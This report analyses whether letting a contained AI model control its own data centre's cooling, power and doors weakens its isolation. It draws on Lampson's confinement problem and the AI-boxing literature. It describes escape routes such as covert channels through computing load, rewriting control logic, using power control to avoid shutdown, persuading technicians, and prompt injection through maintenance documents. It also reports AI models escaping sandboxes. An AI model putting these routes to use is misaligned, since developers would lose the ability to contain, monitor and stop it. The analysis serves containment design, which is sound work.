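# Risks of Giving a Contained AI System Control of Its Own Facility

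## Building control systems and isolated AI

A data centre is a building full of computers and the machinery that powers, cools and protects them. AI developers train and run models there and isolate some of them because they fear theft or do not fully trust the model. A *contained model* is an AI system whose developer lets it act on or communicate with the outside only through approved paths. The *isolation boundary* is the line around the model that only approved information and actions may cross.

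A *building management system* (BMS) is the computer system that monitors and controls a building's heating, cooling and power, and often its doors and alarms. Engineers already automate much of this work with simple software, and a capable AI model could take over more of it. *Facility integration* is any connection that lets a model read from or command equipment in its own building. The developer of a contained model has to ask whether the model is still isolated with such a connection in place, and answering requires knowledge from two fields that specialists mostly treat separately. For example, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines the computing side of an AI data centre and leaves the controls for power and cooling to a separate effort.

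### The equipment of a data centre

Almost all the electricity a computer draws ends up as heat. *State of CPS Security*, a survey by Claroty, which sells protection for industrial and building equipment, puts the heat output of a single rack (a cabinet of servers) at more than 100,000 BTU per hour. That is about 29 kilowatts, as much as some twenty domestic fan heaters. AI halls need a lot of cooling because their racks are tightly packed with accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Chillers cool water, pumps push it through pipes, and air handlers blow the hall's air across cold coils and back to the racks. In many newer halls, the liquid runs right up to the chips. Valves control how much water each unit receives.

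Electricity from the utility passes through switchgear to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that carries the load for the minutes diesel generators need to start. Power distribution units then split the supply among the racks. A short interruption can be expensive. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in large AI clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks.

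The remaining equipment protects people and property. Smoke detectors trigger an alarm and, if necessary, a suppression system that releases gas or water. At a controlled door, a reader sends a badge's data to a door controller, which unlocks the door if the access-control server approves. Cameras record who comes and goes, and public-address speakers carry evacuation messages. A large commercial building might have tens of thousands of sensors for temperature, humidity, leaks and motion, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Federal Facility Control System Cyber Security* (2023), a white paper that gives its author's own views.

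The building management system (BMS) gathers readings from the cooling and power equipment, adjusts temperature, airflow and humidity, and monitors the generators. In many buildings it also oversees the fire and door systems.

An imaginary room, Hall One, will serve as the running example. It contains or depends on:

- forty racks of accelerators that run one contained model, with their storage and network switches
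- two chillers, a set of pumps, and six air handlers, each with a motorised valve on its chilled-water pipe
- a utility feed, a UPS, two diesel generators, and a power distribution unit for each row of racks
- smoke detectors and a gas suppression system
- an entrance with two interlocking doors, badge readers and cameras
- temperature, humidity and leak sensors, and ceiling speakers for announcements
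- a BMS server and an operator's screen in a staffed control room down the corridor, with a remote login that the cooling contractor uses for maintenance

At the outset no cable or radio link joins the model's computers to the building's.

### From a sensor to a valve

*Operational technology* (OT) is computing that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to office or data-processing computing. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) counts building automation, door-access systems and environmental monitoring as OT, along with *industrial control systems* (ICS), which run industrial processes, such as those in a power plant or a water works. In a data centre, the device that moves a cooling valve may well be a programmable logic controller, the same sort of small, rugged computer that runs a production line.

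Most of this equipment works in control loops. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a *setpoint* (the target value), and an *actuator* (a motor, switch, breaker or valve drive that acts on the equipment) makes the correction.

A sensor at the front of a rack measures incoming air at 27 °C and sends the value to the controller of air handler 3, which passes it on to the BMS. The operators want air at 25 °C there, so the BMS sends the controller a new setpoint for the air leaving the air handler, 18 °C instead of 20 °C. The controller's own thermometer at the outlet still reads 20 °C, and the controller uses the gap to calculate how much further to open the chilled-water valve. It then signals the actuator, a small motor on the valve, to open it by that amount. More cold water flows through the coil, the outlet air cools, and some minutes later the reading at the rack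 starts to fall towards 25 °C. The BMS logs each step and plots it on the operator's screen.

Here, an outer loop monitors the racks and sets a target, or setpoint, and an inner loop adjusts the valve to meet it. According to NIST, control systems sometimes nest loops this way, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Both loops are closed, meaning that the result of each correction feeds back into the next measurement. Equipment can also run in an open loop, on fixed settings with no feedback, or in manual mode, where people decide everything. Some OT has no actuator in the loop. For example, when a sensor in a server room reports a high temperature, a person in the control room sees the alarm and switches on an extra air conditioner.

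Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the *Purdue model*, which describes how control devices and office networks relate. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in several countries describe the levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, such as the thermometer and the valve motor in Hall One. Level 1 includes the air handler's controller. Level 2 is supervision of a single process, for instance through a screen that shows only the chillers. Level 3 is supervision of the whole site and includes most of the BMS. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. Real buildings are less orderly. The National Academies white paper describes their networks as subnets inside subnets, with several organisations each responsible for a part.

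CISA and its partners report that predictive machine-learning models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3, for tasks such as early detection of faulty equipment. Large language models are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may analyse data that operators have exported from the control network. A general-purpose model that controlled the valves of Hall One would therefore operate well below the usual levels for such models.

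OT also stays in service longer than office computing. NIST gives a typical working life of 10 to 15 years for OT components, against three to five for office equipment. Operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, so they cannot simply install an update and restart. OT security usually puts safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality. These priorities are sensible for a chiller but fit less well beside a contained model, since much of the purpose of containment is to stop information from getting out, and the people who specified the cooling controls were probably not thinking about that. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of NIST's OT guide in January 2026.

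### BACnet and Modbus

Devices from different manufacturers need a shared set of rules, called a protocol, to exchange messages. Two protocols are common in building control, BACnet and Modbus. BACnet was designed for buildings, and building management systems use it most often. Modbus is older, comes from industrial automation, and is widespread in power meters and UPS equipment.

Traditional BACnet and Modbus lack authentication, so a device does not check who sent it a command. When the controller of air handler 3 receives an instruction to hold 18 °C, nothing in the message proves that the BMS sent it. Messages are also unencrypted, so other equipment on the same network may be able to read them. This design was reasonable when a control network was a few wires inside one building and only the maintenance staff could get at them. But it means that protection depends almost entirely on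 limiting access to the network. Claroty found that most of the building management systems it surveyed still rely on insecure protocols of this sort.

A secure version of BACnet exists, but the National Academies white paper notes that current building security standards do not cover devices at Levels 0 and 1. The BMS might verify every message from the operator's screen and still be unable to tell a true sensor reading from a false one. Hall One uses the traditional versions of both protocols, as is typical for an ordinary building of its age.

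### Why developers isolate a model

Theft is the most familiar reason. Training produces a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, because they hold weights, algorithms and training data in one place. It argues that physical and OT weaknesses matter more when the likely thief is a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, is meant for the most valuable models. It assumes a state attacker whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

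A model that can find and exploit software flaws would also be dangerous if a thief or an employee with too much access misused it. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra models might have reached the level of cyber capability it classes as critical, and it required its strictest safeguards for all work involving them (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

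The third reason is the model's own conduct. A model in training may run code, use tools and pursue a high score in ways nobody intended, and the developer may not yet know how it behaves when it has the chance to do harm. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. They add that defences against states also address much of this threat, and their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. This gap matters here because a contained model, unlike a spy, is already inside the building.

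In the second half of 2026, after an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then gradually restored them under tighter isolation. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by October the company had decided to give frontier models no internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes containment in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) the safeguard for the research stage, before staff and then the public use a model.

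### What an air gap is

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. This is stricter than having no internet access, because a training cluster cut off from the internet can still exchange data with other networks inside the company. OpenAI's August measures were meant to guard against unauthorised access to both the internet and these internal networks.

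Specialists have argued over how to define "air gapped". *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to several candidate definitions on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates. The established definition required that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. One proposal added "or wirelessly". Another ruled out electrical, wireless and any other networking connections, and required both a person and a transfer device for data to cross. These definitions all cover networks and data transfer but don't mention sound, heat or the electricity supply.

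Air gaps are one of several ways to isolate an AI system. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres sometimes need physical air gaps to keep training data clean and legally compliant. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a site for running finished models that relies on strict partitions and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the site much less convenient to use, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

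The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose has no external connections, but it may span several sites joined by encrypted links, so an air gap can enclose more than one building. Its computers are in hardened rooms with radio shielding, no wireless devices, and two interlocking doors at every entrance. These rooms need cold air, power and fire suppression. The draft lets these services pass through the walls but requires that the openings for them keep the perimeter intact.

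In Hall One, the air gap encloses the accelerators, their storage and their switches. Staff carry approved data in and out on drives after checking the contents. The building management system (BMS) server and the contractor's remote login are outside the gap, but the building systems' sensors, valves and speakers are in the same room as the model's computers.

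## What isolation requires, and why facility control might weaken it

The air gap around Hall One rules out network connections to the outside, but whether this is enough to contain the model depends on what containment requires.

### A definition of containment

*Containment* is the set of barriers that hold a model to its approved paths, whatever the model is trying to do. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines it as preventing an AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while also keeping the developers' observations of it trustworthy during tests. A model that could not send messages out but could rewrite its own logs would not count as contained under this definition, because its developers could be judging it on false evidence. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental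 tasks, but the definition applies to any model that its developer does not fully trust.

Ordinary security keeps outsiders out. A contained model is already inside and is allowed to use the accelerators and storage, so checking who may enter does not constrain it. Some measures, such as the air gap in Hall One, obstruct both a hacker trying to get in and a model trying to get out, but the badge readers restrict only people.

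Alignment is the effort to give a model the right goals. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, name two properties that an aligned system might have. One is value learning, in which the AI learns and promotes what people value. The other is corrigibility, in which the AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. They think an AI with both properties would not need containment, but that developers are very unlikely to get them right at the first attempt. Containment lets developers test the AI in the meantime. OpenAI also lists alignment and sandboxing as separate measures. A developer who connects a model to the chillers because it has behaved well so far is therefore relying on alignment and has weakened the containment.

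Engineers mostly design physical safety devices for faults that happen by chance. A cut-out that stops a chiller before its pipes freeze, for example, protects the equipment from a faulty sensor or a careless operator. A hostile model, however, could choose when to cause a fault. A building can be physically safe while containment fails, since small variations in Hall One's temperature could pass information to someone outside even if the temperature stayed within limits all day. Safety and containment sometimes conflict, as when a fire alarm unlocks the doors so that people can escape.

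### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there were capable AI systems to contain. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a firm might use a stranger's payroll software to process its staff's salaries. Existing methods could stop the program from opening files it had no permission to read. But the program has to read the salaries to do its job, and it might pass them on to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the *confinement problem*. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong results.

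Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* run through files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for using the program, which could hide a little information about the data.
- *Covert channels* are paths that carry information although nobody intended them for communication. Lampson's example was the load on the computer, which the program can change and another program on the same machine can observe.

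Total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, would solve the problem. Lampson judged it impractical because programs depend on the operating system for basic things such as reading a disk. He proposed a weaker rule, *transitivity*, under which the customer must either trust or confine any program that a confined program calls. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help the confined program leak it.

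Lampson's rule would apply to Hall One's BMS if the contained model could send it commands, because the BMS would then be a program that the model calls. The BMS is not confined, because the cooling contractor can log in to it from outside. It is not trustworthy in Lampson's sense either, because the controllers under it obey commands from any sender, and its makers probably never considered that a hostile program might use it. The developer would have to bring the whole BMS and everything that exchanges messages with it inside the isolation boundary, or leave the model unconnected. Even this is a minimum, because Lampson was concerned only with information leaks, and a model that controls equipment can also do damage with it.

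For covert channels, Lampson's remedy was *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. The operating system might slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity, so that the load on the machine matches the customer's specification rather than the program's. This can take a lot of computing resources. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that developers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance. One difficulty he raised was that each program would have to see an artificial clock that depends only on its own activity, yet its users could still tell the time in other ways.

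Covert channels are also hard to remove because they usually arise from normal operation. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Many channels in a building arise the same way, for example when a chiller responds to extra heat as designed.

### The literature on boxing an AI

Writers on AI safety later took up the problem, which they called *boxing*. The confined program was now an AI that might look for a way out, and its physical surroundings mattered more.

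Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions and so operates no valves, switches or doors. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A person may act on an answer and so do something the AI could not do itself. A model that runs the chillers is no longer an Oracle, and its developer faces the difficulties created by its control of machinery as well as all those of an Oracle.

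In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues set out what an AI container should do. Developers should know exactly what the AI interacts with and prevent any unintended input or output. Logs should accurately record what the AI computed. Automatic checks called *tripwires* should halt the AI if something looks wrong, and the AI should not be able to remove them or study them in detail. Tests should be repeatable and unable to communicate with one another, and the hardware should return to a clean state afterwards.

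An air gap meets only part of this list. It reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware from the AI. Developers may also create unintended connections while working around technical problems. Babcock and colleagues call it a mistake to assume that cutting the power will always be enough, because an AI that understands its situation could find ways to avoid being shut off. A model with authority over the power distribution units of Hall One would have an obvious advantage in doing so, though Babcock and colleagues were not writing about building controls.

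The 2017 guidelines add that tripwires would be ineffective against an AI with full control over its own hardware, so there should be internal boundaries between the AI and the devices that monitor it. Developers choose the information they give a contained AI, so they can withhold details of its containment. However, Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI able to perform experiments might work out its surroundings. The building's sensors would help it do this by showing how the hall responds to changes.

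Both papers treat a container mainly as software. They discuss the building only in brief remarks, such as the suggestion that developers put the data centre of a very dangerous AI somewhere inaccessible. These remarks do not settle the problem at Hall One, where the model could have a route out through the cooling system even if all the developer's software barriers were sound.

### The argument in four premises

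The case against facility control runs as follows:

1. A model is isolated only if its developer knows every path from the model to the outside and has closed or limited each one.
2. Building systems contain paths that cross the isolation boundary.
3. The safeguards around the model run on building systems.
4. A model with access to building systems could use them to get around its isolation, and might.

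Therefore, each time a developer gives the AI system control over part of its facility, isolation weakens unless the developer cuts the path or makes the affected safeguard independent. An *independent safeguard* still works when the system it guards against has failed or is hostile. OpenAI's central system for halting models is partly independent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* that the system blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order and does not rely on each research job to shut itself down. Frontier research jobs also stop if the central system fails.

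Premise 1 is close to Lampson's view, but it allows for limited paths as well as closed ones. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about particular buildings. In Hall One, the BMS has an outside login, the speakers are in the same room as the racks, and the door locks and cameras need power. An engineer could make these premises false by removing the relevant links, and the argument would then not apply to that building.

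Premise 4 does not require proof that the model is hostile. If the developer isolated the model because it could not rule out bad conduct, it has little reason to rule out such conduct when the model operates the cooling system. There is also some evidence of such conduct. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during tests with reduced safeguards, its models circumvented controls intended to isolate them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported a further escape from a sandbox that September.

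A developer that isolates its model only to prevent theft might reject premise 4 because it trusts the model's conduct. It still has a reason to be careful, because an ordinary network link between the model's computers and the BMS carries traffic both ways, and a thief who got into the BMS could use that link to try to reach the weights.

Facility control can weaken isolation even if the model never escapes. Suppose the developer lets the model choose the setpoint for air handler 3 to save electricity. The model's network is now linked to a server that outsiders can reach, and the contractor's screen displays numbers that the model chose. If the same air handler cools the computers that record the model's activity, the model can also affect the equipment that monitors it. The developer used to inspect only the drives that staff carried out of the hall, but now it must also account for every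 command to the building management system.

### Three hard cases

A model that only reads temperatures is still contained if the readings arrive over a link that physically cannot carry anything back. The model gains no way to act or send messages, and the developer has approved the information that comes in. If the model has to request each reading, though, the requests are outgoing messages, and the developer must limit them like any others.

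The readings may also reveal more than they appear to. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) raises the privacy concern that energy use patterns could be correlated with what occupants are doing. In Hall One, a small rise in temperature near the entrance might mean staff are present. A daily average for the whole hall would reveal much less than live readings from every rack, and it might serve the developer's purpose just as well.

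A model that advises a technician is harder to classify. It isn't connected to the building's controls, and the technician can refuse any suggestion. How much protection this provides depends on how well the technician can judge the advice. A technician who understands the cooling plant and can check other instruments might catch a harmful recommendation. One who has followed two hundred good suggestions in a row may enter the next without checking it, in which case the model effectively controls the setpoint.

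Babcock and colleagues note that an action can look harmless even if it releases an AI, especially to people who do not understand the significance of plugging something in. They and other writers on boxing also cite experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had money to lose. Others repeated the result. These were informal role-plays between humans, so they show that persuasion is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would work on trained staff. The developer of Hall One could reduce the risk by having the model choose from a short list of settings that engineers had already approved. The model would then have little room to slip in a message or an unusual request, though the technician would still need to check that the choice made sense.

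In the last case the model has no access to the building, but its computing load still changes the demand for cooling. If each of the forty racks in Hall One drew 29 kilowatts, together they would give off about 1.2 megawatts of heat. When the model computes less, the racks give off less heat, the chillers slow down, and the BMS records the change. The contractor can see that record from outside the building.

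If the model does not intend this effect, the path is a *side channel*, which means equipment leaks information without anyone trying to send it. An outsider might learn when a training run started or stopped. If the model changed its workload on purpose to convey something, the same path would be a covert channel. Such a channel closely resembles Lampson's example of the load on a shared computer, and the 2017 guidelines briefly mention that an AI might use its power consumption this way.

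So the air gap did not fully contain the model in Hall One even before anyone proposed facility control. The developer could apply masking and hold the racks' power draw near a fixed level, but this would use extra electricity or computing time. Keeping detailed cooling and power records inside the building would take fewer resources, but it would not hide the load from the electricity supplier. Facility control would weaken isolation further, because the model could then alter the cooling directly as well as through its workload.

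### If perfect isolation is impossible

The computing-load case suggests an objection to the whole argument. The objection is that if no model is ever perfectly isolated, perfect isolation cannot be the standard, and a connection to the chillers only adds one more imperfection to many. Every computer uses power and gives off heat, so every model has some path to the outside. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI concedes that even several layers of isolation are not guaranteed to stop a more capable model from breaking through.

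Premise 1 does not require perfect isolation, which the objection is right to call unattainable. A developer can count the paths it knows about and limit what each one carries. Lampson recommended this as a less demanding alternative for a customer who could accept some leakage, and he estimated that restricting the form of a bill could cut the leak through it to a few bits or tens of bits. Even if Hall One already leaks somewhat, a developer can compare it before and after a proposed connection by asking how many paths the connection adds, how much they can carry and who is at the other end.

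Limits on a channel's speed are worth having. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, come to eight trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to leak at one bit per second. A 100-bit password would take less than two minutes. A slow channel is therefore a minor threat to the weights but a serious one to short secrets, which the developer can choose to keep away from the model.

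The count could go into a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such documents as an aspiration and says that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. One difficulty here is that a list of paths contains only those somebody has thought of. Connecting a large building system to the model adds many components at once, and probably some unlisted paths. An unlisted path has no limit on it, so the developer needs several different barriers and should test them for leaks.

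Limiting how much information the model can send also does little to stop harmful commands. An instruction to unlock a door or cut the power to a row of racks can be as short as a single bit, so slowing the channel down would not prevent the harm. The developer has to withhold the connection or install a separate control that can refuse the command and that the model cannot reach.

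## Degrees of control, from reading a sensor to changing control logic

A developer who connects a contained model to the building that houses it has to decide how much control to give it. Facility integration can range from sending the model a nightly file of temperature readings to letting it reprogram a chiller. The choice also determines who or what can still stop the model.

### Six degrees of control

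The table sets out a ladder of control, with examples from Hall One.

| Degree of control | Example | What the model gains | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The BMS runs air handler 3 without the model | Nothing beyond the effect of its computing load on the cooling | The existing controls |
| Exported data | The BMS sends out a file of temperatures each night | Knowledge of the hall | Staff can reduce or end the export |
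| Advice to a person | The model suggests 19 °C and a technician decides | Influence over equipment, through a person | The technician can refuse |
| Setpoints within fixed limits | The model picks any value from 18 to 22 °C | Action without approval, inside a range | A fixed rule rejects other values, and an operator can take over |
| Direct commands | The model opens the valve or stops a chiller | Control of the equipment itself | Cut-outs built into the equipment, or an operator who notices in time |
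| Changes to logic or limits | The model rewrites the controller's program or raises the 22 °C limit | Control of the rules that restrain it | Only protections that the model cannot edit |

*Control logic* is the program a controller follows. It determines when a valve opens, the order in which pumps start, and which readings trigger an alarm.

Some of these steps are bigger than others. Exported data goes only to the model, but once the model sends out advice, someone may act on it. When the model sets temperatures itself, nobody approves each change, though a fixed rule still rejects values outside the allowed range. If the model can edit that rule, the rule no longer reliably limits it either.

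Changes to control logic also remain in effect after operators disconnect the model. If the model has only been choosing setpoints, the BMS can return to its old values as soon as the model is disconnected, but an altered program keeps running until someone notices the change and restores a trusted copy.

A real system can have more than one degree of control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling of two commercial buildings, in which the software chose setpoints and also switched equipment on and off. Calling a model's output "advice" can also understate its control. If a technician installs controller code that the model wrote, the model has changed the control logic with the technician's help, and a fault in a page of code is much harder to spot than an odd temperature.

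Data centre operators are less willing to trust AI with greater degrees of control. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and studies how they run, surveyed owners and operators in spring 2026. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report that 71% would trust a suitably trained AI system to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31% would trust it to adjust settings such as cooling setpoints within predefined ranges, and 16% to change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment automatically. The survey did not specify a type of AI. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, knew of no product that made such configuration changes.

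### Narrow controllers

When a company announces that AI runs its cooling, it usually means a *narrow controller*, which is software built for one control task, with no general abilities. In this report, the term also implies that the software is separate from the contained model. According to Uptime Institute's *Vendors are unreasonably optimistic about AI in operations* (2026), AI cooling controls often rely on older machine-learning techniques. Smolaks considers established, non-generative models a good fit for cooling, where dozens of variables interact.

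Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, uses a controller of this kind. Benitez (2026) explains in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* that the controller makes small changes to the temperature and humidity of the airflow, observes the effect on energy use and favours changes that worked. A separate gateway translates each recommendation for the local equipment and blocks any that would take the site outside safe operating conditions.

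Such a controller could run Hall One's cooling without giving the contained model any access. It outputs only a few numbers, so it cannot write software or persuade a technician, and a thief who copied it would gain little. If the contained model chose the same numbers instead, the energy bill might be the same, but a system that the developer does not fully trust would be operating equipment outside its isolation boundary.

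The two arrangements can overlap, however. A contained model that writes the narrow controller's code or picks its training data has indirect control over the cooling. A controller in the cloud creates another difficulty, because building data leaves the site and commands come back. Most AI applications for managing data centres need only a server or two, according to Smolaks, so a developer could probably keep a narrow controller on site and outside the model's network.

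### DeepMind's cooling work at Google, 2016 to 2018

The best-known cooling project went from advice to automatic control in two years. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that recommended settings to operators. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained several sets of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set predicted *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two other sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

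Google tested the system at a working data centre and compared periods with the recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao reported that cooling used 40% less energy and that the site's overall energy overhead fell by 15%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 paper criticised the well-known 40% figure for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

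Google's operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could carry them out itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, cloud software took a snapshot of the cooling system and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picked the best combination that met a list of safety constraints and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again before acting.

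This double check was one of eight safety mechanisms. Operators defined the first list of constraints, and the local system had its own. The software discarded any low-confidence action. If the AI violated a constraint anyway, the system moved automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change in the equipment. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, which handed control to conventional on-site rules.

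Savings grew from 12% when automatic control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that they had given up some savings by keeping the system within a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured.

The local check is the most useful part of Google's design for containment because it ran separately from the software it checked. The operator override also depended on this separation, because operators who left AI mode fell back on local rules. If the controller had been able to rewrite those rules, the override would have been much less effective.

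### Deployments and trials in 2025 and 2026

Some later papers report smaller savings but describe the testing in more detail. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on records of past operation, so it did not have to learn by trial and error on live equipment. They then ran it for 2,000 hours in a working data centre, where it cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21% and broke no safety or operating limits.

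Equinix reports that its controller saves 900 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year at a site in Frankfurt and improved annual PUE by 10% at one in Singapore. FLUIX AI (2026) announced in June that its software had taken direct control of cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, within guardrails set by the operators. The company reports a 6.6% improvement in PUE over several months without a breach of service commitments. However, its headline energy saving of 0.4 MWh a day is a modelled figure.

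A trial by NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin, due to run from July 2026 to March 2027, links computing and cooling more closely. According to the trade outlet Refindustry, the companies will use data on server behaviour to help predict heat, then control air conditioning, heat-source equipment and liquid cooling together.

Other figures are weaker evidence. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) reports savings of over 24% from a Penn State system that advises operators, but the researchers tested it on a simulated data centre. Siemens advertises average cooling savings of 40% across more than 500 installations of its own product. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. A site with badly tuned cooling has more to gain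 than one that engineers have already optimised.

### The case for automation

The energy at stake is large. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and will use 945 by 2030. The agency puts cooling at 7 to 30% of a data centre's demand. Zhan and colleagues put it at 30 to 40% for a typical site.

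Hall One's racks draw about 1.16 megawatts. At the average PUE in the 2026 Uptime survey, 1.52, cooling and other overheads would add about 0.6 megawatts, or 5,300 MWh a year. If four-fifths of that went to cooling, cutting cooling energy by 14 to 21% would save roughly 600 to 900 MWh a year, worth $60,000 to $90,000 at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour.

The saved power may be worth more to an AI developer than the saved money. The same saving averages 70 to 100 kilowatts, enough for about two more racks and their cooling. In a hall that cannot get a bigger grid connection, those racks would add around 5% more computing. The hall can only run them if the saving also holds on the hottest days, when the cooling works hardest, and an annual average does not show whether it does.

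Automation has other advantages over advice. Smolaks says advisory systems cannot match the efficiency gains of full control, which fits the experience of Google's operators. Software can adjust settings all night, which helps because more than half of the operators in the 2026 survey had trouble finding qualified staff. It can also find strategies that people miss. Google's system surprised the operators by learning to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

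All this makes a good case for a narrow controller. The contained model would be worth using instead only if it contributed something extra, perhaps knowledge of its own workload. A system that knew a training run was about to start could cool the hall in advance. But the job scheduler could give a narrow controller a rough forecast. The forecast would still carry information across the isolation boundary, so the developer would have to limit its detail, but this is a much smaller concession than letting the model command the chillers.

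A general-purpose model could also read manuals, interpret alarms and diagnose unfamiliar faults, but a separate model outside the isolation boundary could do this work, with a person reviewing the results. None of the data-centre trials above measures what a contained model would save beyond a good narrow controller, so the developer would be weakening isolation without knowing how much it would gain. A single outage could also cancel the gain. In the 2026 survey, 71% of operators who gave a cost for a significant or worse outage put it at $100,000 or more, which is more than Hall One would save in a year.

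### Language models in heating and cooling

Evidence on general-purpose models comes mostly from ordinary buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Four studies reached the pilot stage in a real building, and two of these reported the same deployment. None described sustained operation. Neubauer and colleagues judged none of the studies ready for adoption, three near-term and the other 63 suitable only for research.

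About half of the studies concerned computer models of buildings, where an engineer can catch a mistake before it affects anything. Only 15 were mainly about control, and 12 of these used simulation alone. The exception that attracted the most attention was *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), a trial at an office in Japan. A generative model used sensor readings and workers' comments on their comfort to choose the temperature setpoints. The office used up to 47.92% less electricity for heating and cooling, and comfort improved.

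Neubauer and colleagues classify this trial as human-in-the-loop, with the occupants' feedback as a safeguard. Such feedback is a weaker check than an operator who approves each setpoint, and it would not carry over to Hall One, where the cooling serves racks rather than people who can report discomfort. The trial also covered only about seven and a half weeks.

The review groups the studies into levels by who is responsible for the final action, and these levels roughly match the middle of the ladder. A model may advise a person, produce something for a person to review, issue low-risk commands such as comfort setpoints, or issue high-risk commands such as an emergency boiler shutdown. No study let a language model issue high-risk commands. Neubauer and colleagues say that letting a model do more than advise would require software that enforces limits, a fallback controller with fixed rules,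 and independent sensors to catch errors, none of which they found in current prototypes.

They also point to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A model that helps with maintenance reads manuals and work orders, some written by outside contractors. In Hall One, outsiders could influence the contained model this way even if it could send nothing back. The developer would need to check where each document came from before letting it in.

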